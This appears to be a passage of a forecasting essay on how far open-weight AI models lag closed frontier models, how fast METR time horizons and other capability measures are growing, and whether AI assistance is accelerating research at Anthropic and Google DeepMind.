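Two other groups reached figures close to Epoch AI's and CAISI's using different methods. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, in what it calls a simplified reproduction. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) rejected the idea of one continuous trend and divided the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they picked the benchmarks people cared about at the time, set the best score on each at 100 and averaged the results. They then measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

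In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, an updated DeepSeek-R1 closed the gap after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are very few to base a rule on, and the last halving depends on measuring from Opus 4.5. Measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their own tests, the time fell by less than a third. Their work is still useful because they measure how long open models take to match a leap by one closed developer, which is close to the question about Mythos Preview. They also pair GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, as CAISI did using different tests.

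Raschka measured the gap with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, K3.1 Pro had 337 and Ergo had 323. The leading Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind and the leading American one was 177 days behind, so a forecast restricted to American developers would have to assume about twice the lag. Several flagship releases on his chart were roughly two to six months behind at release.

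Nearly all these figures count from the public release of the closed model. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier and colleagues give the extreme case of GPT-4, which OpenAI released 218 days after training ended. The technical gap between developers is the measured lag plus the closed developer's release delay, minus the open developer's, and outsiders rarely know either delay.

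The estimated lag also depends on what hardware the model must run on. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, compared with three to six months in the general estimates.

The choice of tests can change a single model's measured lag severalfold. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the look-back procedure to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as it stood in June. It puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4 and 3.4 months behind, while CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April, it gives a lag of 2.2 months, compared with about eight months in CAISI (2026).

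### Public and private tests

One explanation for such differences is that open models do better on tests whose questions are public. Håvard Ihle, who runs the private benchmark WeirdML, examined this in *How far behind are open models?* (2026), using results from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

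Ihle's method measures the time between a closed model crossing a threshold on a benchmark and an open model crossing the same one. The thresholds are usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 crossed on 20 January 2025, and each counts as a gap of 4.3 months. Many benchmarks have results for only some of the important models, so Ihle dropped a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it first. He used Claude Opus 4.7 for most of these judgements and overruled it in some cases, always to keep a data point it had excluded. About 110 data points remained.

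If he is right, the estimates of three to five months mostly describe performance on familiar material, and the lag on new problems is nearly twice as long. The two sets of benchmarks have no tests in common, but in both the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The result is therefore less likely to come from one or two peculiar tests.

Several things could account for the difference between public and private tests, and they have different consequences for a forecast.

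Open developers may have tuned their models to the public benchmark questions. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found that Kimi K3 had exceptionally strong scores but also "some brittleness", which he took as a sign of tuning to benchmarks. Anthropic competes with K3's developer, Moonshot AI, but Cloutier and colleagues, who work for neither company, had a similar experience. They write that K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their composite, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

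Nathan Lambert of Interconnects also presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he calls it naive and incorrect to think that overfitting alone explains their success. That seems right, since a model that had only memorised answers would do badly on every private test, whereas open models match closed models' scores on private tests some months later.

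**Poor hosting.** Testers who want to keep their questions secret from the developer often rent an open model from another company. Errors in that company's set-up can make the model slightly worse without anyone noticing, which would lengthen the gap mainly on private tests. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 suggests that this is not the main cause. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and checked for mistakes by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. It still found a six-month lag, and a wide gap on PortBench, its unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages.

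Some private test questions reach the developers of closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. To test closed models, ARC-AGI's organisers have to send their questions to the developers' services, whereas questions for open models go to outside hosts. This exposure could raise closed models' scores and make the gap on private tests look too long. It affects four of Ihle's eight private tests, because FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each appear in two versions. A fifth, FictionLiveBench, has an undocumented grading method. That leaves WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons as cleanly run private tests.

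The evidence from those three still points to a long lag. Lambert says open models are very far behind on the WeirdML test. A commenter on Ihle's article noted that the last Chinese model METR had tested was Kimi K2 from November 2025. It had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

Only three of the nine public benchmarks had an independent tester who ran every model the same way. On Humanity's Last Exam, all the open models' first crossings in Ihle's data rest on scores reported by the models' own developers, which may be flattering. The lag of four to six months on public benchmarks may therefore be too short, partly for reasons unrelated to training on leaked questions.

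The private tests tend to contain stranger problems, and open models may be weaker at unfamiliar reasoning. Ihle's data can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject, because all three benchmarks he classes as reasoning tests are private. A result from Epoch AI is consistent with a weakness at unfamiliar reasoning. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on its test about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, an unusual visual task.

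CAISI's scores show how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. They cover two software tests, SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and PortBench:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Mythos Preview (restricted) | 89.6% | 80.1% |

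GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, but by 36 on PortBench, which suggests that its developer tuned it to the public test. The comparison with Opus 4.8 shows little sign of this. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 on PortBench, but Opus 4.8 has about 2.2 times the odds of success on both. Opus 4.8 also beats GPT-5.5 on the public test and falls 17 points behind it on PortBench. Either Anthropic also tuned its model to the public test, or translating whole programs is a separate skill at which GPT-5.5 is unusually good. The table supports the claim that public tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, but less firmly than the comparison with GPT-5.5 alone.

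The threshold method probably also exaggerates the lag somewhat. When an open model takes a private test after a long interval, it may cross several thresholds at once, including low ones that closed models crossed long before. Ihle counts all of these gaps, unless the same pair of models produced them or he thinks another open model would have crossed earlier. In one of his data points, Kimi K2.5 closes a ten-month gap, although he agrees that the model itself was less than ten months behind. The look-back procedure would have counted only the gap at the model's actual score.

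The known faults of private tests mostly make the lag look too long, and those of public tests mostly make it look too short. Eight to ten months is therefore likely somewhat high for new problems, and four months is likely low. CAISI's figures of six and eight months, from a mix of public and unpublished tests that it ran itself, fall in between. For general ability on tasks that developers have not prepared for, a forecaster would do better to start from six to eight months than from the more popular four. Ihle suspects that the lag in real work is longer still, because the large closed developers learn from more business customers, but he calls this speculation. Epoch AI separately estimates a lag of six to seven months for attacks on software.

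All of these figures come only from gaps that open models have already closed. No open-weight model had matched Claude Fable 5.2's 368 points by 3 December 2026, so the averages don't include that lag. A forecaster who applies a past lag to Mythos Preview assumes that its lead will last about as long as earlier leads did.

### What a constant lag means in task length

A lag in months also hides how different the models are in use. Suppose that the time horizon of closed models doubles every d months, and that open models follow the same path L months later. The open horizon today is then the closed horizon of L months ago, and the closed horizon has since doubled L/d times. So:

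> closed horizon / open horizon = 2^(L/d)

Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and closed doubling time of 5.5 months imply that closed models have a time horizon 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as that of open models at the same date. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model at that date would have had one of just under seven hours. Mozilla says closed models still have an edge on tasks of eight to twelve hours, and that neither kind of model does the job beyond twelve. That division is too sharp, because a horizon marks an even chance of success, so Opus 4.6 would fail half of its 12-hour tasks and complete some longer ones.

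With a constant lag and a constant doubling time, the ratio stays at 1.74 but the difference in hours keeps growing. When closed models had a horizon of one hour, open models were about 25 minutes short of it. At 12 hours they are 5 hours short, and at 48 hours they would be 20 hours short. An employer with a two-day task would notice the difference much more than an employer with a one-hour task did, even though the lag in months was the same.

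If progress speeds up, the ratio grows too. The table gives it for three lags, roughly those from Epoch AI, from CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 and from Ihle's private benchmarks, and for three doubling times:

| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 2.8 times | 4.0 times |
| 9 months | 3.1 times | 4.8 times | 8.0 times |

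If closed models went from doubling every 5.5 months to doubling every three, the ratio could double while the lag stayed at six months. Open developers would have to speed up just as much to keep the lag from growing.

The formula holds only while open and closed models improve at the same rate. Mozilla's own fit has open models doubling every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5. If that fit is right, the lag is shrinking and 1.74 applies at only one point in time. But METR has tested few open models, so their doubling time is much less certain than closed models'.

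## Checking whether the frontier is still advancing fast

A restricted model becomes a baseline only when later models pass it. Ranking the models can show whether later ones are better than Mythos Preview, but how fast the frontier is still advancing is harder to measure, because any estimate of speed depends on the choice of test.

### Mythos Preview and its successors

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In CAISI's two software tests, GPT-5.5 came within 2 points of Mythos Preview on PortBench and fell 9 points short on SWE-Bench Verified. The public frontier had nearly reached Mythos Preview within weeks, but had not passed it on these tests.

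For the newest models the comparison has to run through intermediate ones, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has scores for version 5.1 but none for Mythos Preview. The chain starts in June with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 set records in software engineering, knowledge work and several other areas. Version 5.1 followed in September and version 5.2 about ten weeks later, and Anthropic reports both on the same tests:

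| Test | Subject | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Rediscovery (Mythos) | Finding known software flaws again | 78.3% | 89.6% |
| CyScenarioBench (Mythos) | Hacking scenarios | 61.7% | 76.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (Fable) | Programming | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (Fable) | Scientific research on a computer | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (Fable) | Hard academic questions | 65.6% | 74.2% |
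| AA-Briefcase (Fable) | Knowledge work, marked against a rubric | 61.5% | 66.1% |

On CVE Rediscovery, Mythos 5.2 failed about half as often as Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary line of models, also beat Mythos 5.1 on both hacking tests when Anthropic ran it without safeguards, scoring 81.3% and 67.6%. Mythos Preview could still be ahead only if it were much better at hacking than the models Anthropic built to replace it. Those models could be slightly worse than Mythos Preview and still be "comparable", but hardly that much worse.

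The frontier part of the new-baseline claim is almost certainly true of what Anthropic's models can do, but it is less true of what an ordinary customer can use, because Anthropic's filters still send many cybersecurity questions from Fable 5.2 to the older Opus 4.8. Security teams have to apply for fuller access.

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgement mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic, which could also edit METR's summary. The task is a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

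A higher score may not make much difference to the person using the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, or Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos Preview. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Working 1.8 times as fast is a large gain for models released four months apart, although a script's running time is among the easiest results to measure.

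### The growth in task length

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how fast the frontier is advancing. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In its standard set-up, a model gets tools, self-contained instructions and a limit on time and text, and a program can check the outcome. The people who supply the human times are skilled but new to the project, so a task's length reflects the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. On tasks as long as its horizon, a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take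 people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The doubling time can be recalculated from the two horizons. Going from 1 hour to 27 takes log₂ 27, or 4.75, doublings, and March 2025 to November 2026 is 20 months:

> 20 months / 4.75 doublings = 4.2 months per doubling

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, one hour would have grown to about 47 hours over the same period. The difference may arise partly because METR fits its trend to many models, while this calculation uses only two points, so an error in either one affects the result. The calculation also runs to the date of METR's report, which is later than the release of the models METR tested. If a model first reached 27 hours in August, the interval is 17 months and the doubling time is 3.6 months.

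The two horizons also come from different sets of tasks, which can affect the estimated doubling time a good deal. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days (3.6 months) to 89 (2.9 months). METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The fitted 3.6 months is the better estimate for forecasting, and 4.2 months could serve as a slow case.

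Another pair of points is too uncertain to establish a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and going from 12 hours to 27 by November would mean a doubling time of about eight months, which would be a sharp slowdown. However, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 12-hour estimate a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 13 months of progress at METR's current rate. The interval is this wide because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be four months, and if it was 66 hours, the horizon would have shrunk by November.

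Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her January figure, but the tasks had become harder by then, so the result doesn't clearly support either view.

Saturation also prevents a comparison in hours between Mythos Preview and later models. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

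### Other measures of speed

The frontier score on the ECI rose by about 13 points a year from August 2025 to April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, that rate implies a doubling every four and a half months.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon idea to the machine-learning problems of WeirdML. Its horizons rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to almost 38 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). These horizons differ greatly from METR's, which gave Opus 4.6 only 12 hours, but the growth rates are fairly close.

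An older estimate for hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI calls this an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
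|---|---|---|
| METR, original tasks | 2024 to January 2026 | 3.6 months |
| METR, tasks revised in January 2026 | 2024 to January 2026 | 2.9 months |
| METR, November 2026 | Up to November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| METR, two points only | March 2025 to November 2026 | 4.2 months |
| ECI, converted to task length | August 2025 to April 2026 | 4.5 months |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months |
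| AISI, hacking tasks | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months or less |

None of these estimates points to a stall, and all but the oldest are under five months. It is much less clear whether progress has sped up. The ECI frontier rose 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 17 points a year. It then rose at 13 points a year, which is, if anything, slower.

By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The range around that estimate is about 1.3 to 3 times, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement).

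Epoch AI's public scores show only a little of this acceleration. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 17 points a year from there to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Most of the doubling probably comes from models that were restricted or that appeared after April.

The measurements may also be unreliable. In April, Lee (2026) argued in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that an apparent acceleration on METR's chart might be a statistical artefact. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and denies that any scale of AI capability has equal steps. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody can show that a benchmark point, an ECI point or a doubling of task length always means the same amount of improvement. On that view, whether AI is "improving exponentially"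 or "hitting the wall" depends on the scale used.

Lewis's argument is a good reason to distrust fine comparisons of speed, such as 13 ECI points a year against 17, but it weakens the new-baseline claim much less. Stretching or compressing a scale never changes which of two models scores higher, so Mythos 5.2 stays ahead of Mythos 5.1. Rescaling also doesn't change the lag of open models, because the lag is measured in months.

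### Freelance projects and mathematics

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

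More than half of that rise came with a single model, Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%, and the best of the other models in Anthropic's comparison were Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Extrapolating from the scores available just before Fable 5.2 came out would have badly underestimated it, and extrapolating from the latest jump would be rash for the same reason. Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional on most projects.

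Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, rose even faster. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 94% by September. This is strong evidence that progress beat expectations, but the benchmark will be of little use for measuring further progress, because even a much better model could gain only six more points.

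Unsolved problems in mathematics have no such ceiling, and no developer can train a model on answers nobody has found. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

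By July, a counterexample found with Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify, but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in analysis.

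All three results came after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and two came from a different company, so Anthropic was not the only company advancing the frontier. We can't measure the rate of progress from these results because a list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts. They also come from a field where a correct answer can be recognised with certainty, which is where critics expect AI to look best.

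### Work that is hard to check

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor tidy work because success has to be scored mechanically, so designers tend to avoid the messier tasks that fill most working days. METR largely agrees, describing its own tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. It also found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's early data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Those models are now well out of date, so although the figure shows that a gap existed, it doesn't measure the gap today.

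Developers also focus training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as programming and mathematics. This lets them use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in these two fields, which AI companies had explicitly targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which tested models without outside tools, a set-up that recent training had not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it might have missed a change.

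OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how its agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Completing about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon of around three hours in that work, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

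Naam gets a far larger gap when he compares 80% horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Using ECI scores, he estimates that the best model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks would have been 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The larger ratios are probably too high. METR's 27 hours in November was a 50% horizon, and a model's 80% horizon is shorter. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or a little under seven hours. That is still about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to the 33 that Naam finds using the same models for both measurements. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

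Task length also seems to matter less in OpenAI's research than on METR's tasks. Success falls from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. If the odds of success halved with each doubling of length, the rate would fall to about 20% on a three-hour task. The agents apparently fail at some kinds of work even when the task is short and succeed at others even when it is long, which would also explain the wide gap in success rates between checking training runs and writing inference code.

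METR has started to directly test work that is harder to score. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) gave it a task called Sunlight, in which a model conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Models were weaker on the tasks in the November update that call for judgement than they were in coding. They failed, for example, to design a useful evaluation, and Newsroom America reports that they were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied the limits of AI evaluations, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

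But models can score low on such work and still be improving at it quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, while on coding and optimisation they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures whole pieces of paid work against a professional's, the best score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. The frontier therefore seems to be advancing even where a program can't mark the answers, although the gains there start from a lower level and there are far fewer measurements of them.

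The objection is weakest for hacking, the ability that made Mythos Preview famous. Hacking is among the easiest skills to practise and score because an attack on software either works or doesn't. Fast progress on checkable tasks is therefore a fair guide to how soon later models will pass Mythos Preview at hacking, but a much poorer guide to how soon they can run a research project.

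## Judging whether the pace will last

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the 27-hour time horizon of November 2026 would grow about tenfold in a year, to some 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. This calculation uses only past time horizons, so the result would be the same even if chip deliveries stopped tomorrow. The trend will last only as long as the research, computing power and money behind it continue, so a forecaster has to examine all three. The research has changed most in 2026, because AI models now do part of it.

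### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence on AI-assisted research. The doubled rate of improvement that METR found applies to well-specified tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees got access to them. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

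Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for that gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. For the new-baseline claim, 1.4 is arguably more useful, because the frontier is the best that any developer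 has reached.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

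Outsiders can't check the last two judgements. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the redactions include "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the pace will last. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

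An earlier episode still gives some reason to take METR's reading seriously. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

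### How much help a doubling requires

Doubling the pace of a whole laboratory takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model to show why. Cotra took no part in her colleagues' assessment.

Capability grows because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods. Let c be the yearly growth that comes from compute and s the growth that comes from methods. If the total doubles while c stays the same, methods have to supply c + 2s instead of s, so:

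> required speed-up in methods = 2 + c/s

If compute and methods used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up.

Better methods in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and multiply each other, output rises with the square root of labour, so developing methods two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, and Anthropic's staff put the figure at twelve.

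That agreement is weaker support than it looks. The model's answer could easily be five or twenty instead of ten, and people who report how much AI speeds them up tend to count extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined why a large rise in the amount of code a company writes need not mean an equal rise in research. As one reader of his analysis pointed out, if coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half can't be shortened, useful output can at most double, even if coding becomes instant.

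The model also implies that a constant amount of AI help would not sustain the doubled pace, because each discovery takes more work than the one before. The help would have to keep growing. It may well do so, since better models are better assistants, and progress could then accelerate further. The pace would stay as it is now only if the help grew at a rate within a fairly narrow range, so forecasters should not treat a constant pace as the cautious assumption.

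### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its research progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind put down to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

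Six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to tell the Financial Times the opposite. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He did not claim that the process runs without people. Google had released four of the models between 13 October and 18 November.

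The two statements can both be true. If new ideas had become harder to find and AI assistance made up for it, the index would rise at its old rate, but AI would still be a major factor because progress would have slowed without it. The statements also cover different things. Four variants in five weeks is a fast release schedule, but a company can release more often without improving its best model any faster. The October finding also predates the three models that came after Argon.

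Google DeepMind's steady index is harder to reconcile with METR's finding at Anthropic, but the companies may be in different positions. FutureSearch, which publishes and grades forecasts, notes that Argon debuted in ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index. If Google's researchers relied mainly on their own company's models, they had weaker help than Anthropic's did. The two groups also used different indices, and METR's results for one company's scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending only on the analysis. Each company also chose what to disclose about itself, though METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

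Together, the two reports are consistent with a frontier that is speeding up, with one company responsible for much of the change. A forecaster should therefore not apply Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry.

### A direct test of research skill

Company-wide figures mix the effects of AI with those of hiring, compute and management. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of research skill, the ability to choose which experiments to run and draw the right conclusions from them.

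Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them private. The model being tested designed experiments but could not write code. A fixed coding agent ran every experiment and reported the results, so a model could not score well just by being good at programming. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours overall. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the standard.

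The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. A model that reaches the expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours has a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

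The frontier multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. That break shows why extending a fitted trend is risky. Someone who extended the old rate for ten months would have predicted a rise of about 1.6 times, while the new rate produces a tenfold rise.

However, the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' results, grew at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months. The difference probably arises because scores improve quickly at the start of an attempt and slowly near the end. If an expert works for 40 hours but gains very little after the first 15, a model that is only slightly better throughout could pass the expert's final score at 15 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2.7. The three-month doubling time is therefore evidence that models waste less computing over time, not that their research gets twice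 as good every three months.

The tasks also came with a clear score that showed whether an idea had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models also did not have to decide which problem was worth working on. None of 540 final submissions from models was an invention, meaning a solution with a component not already in the literature. But the experts produced none either, so the result reflects what 40-hour tasks demand more than a weakness peculiar to AI.

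If the trend continued and carried over to real laboratories, progress in methods could become self-sustaining. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this could happen in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still went to people, it would happen only under favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took up more than about 30% of spending. Google DeepMind's figure is that 88% of its code changes needed a person, which suggests that it was still some way from full automation.

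### Money, chips and power

AI assistance does not remove the need for computing power, and the largest technology companies were spending heavily on it in 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives capital spending plans for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together, the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

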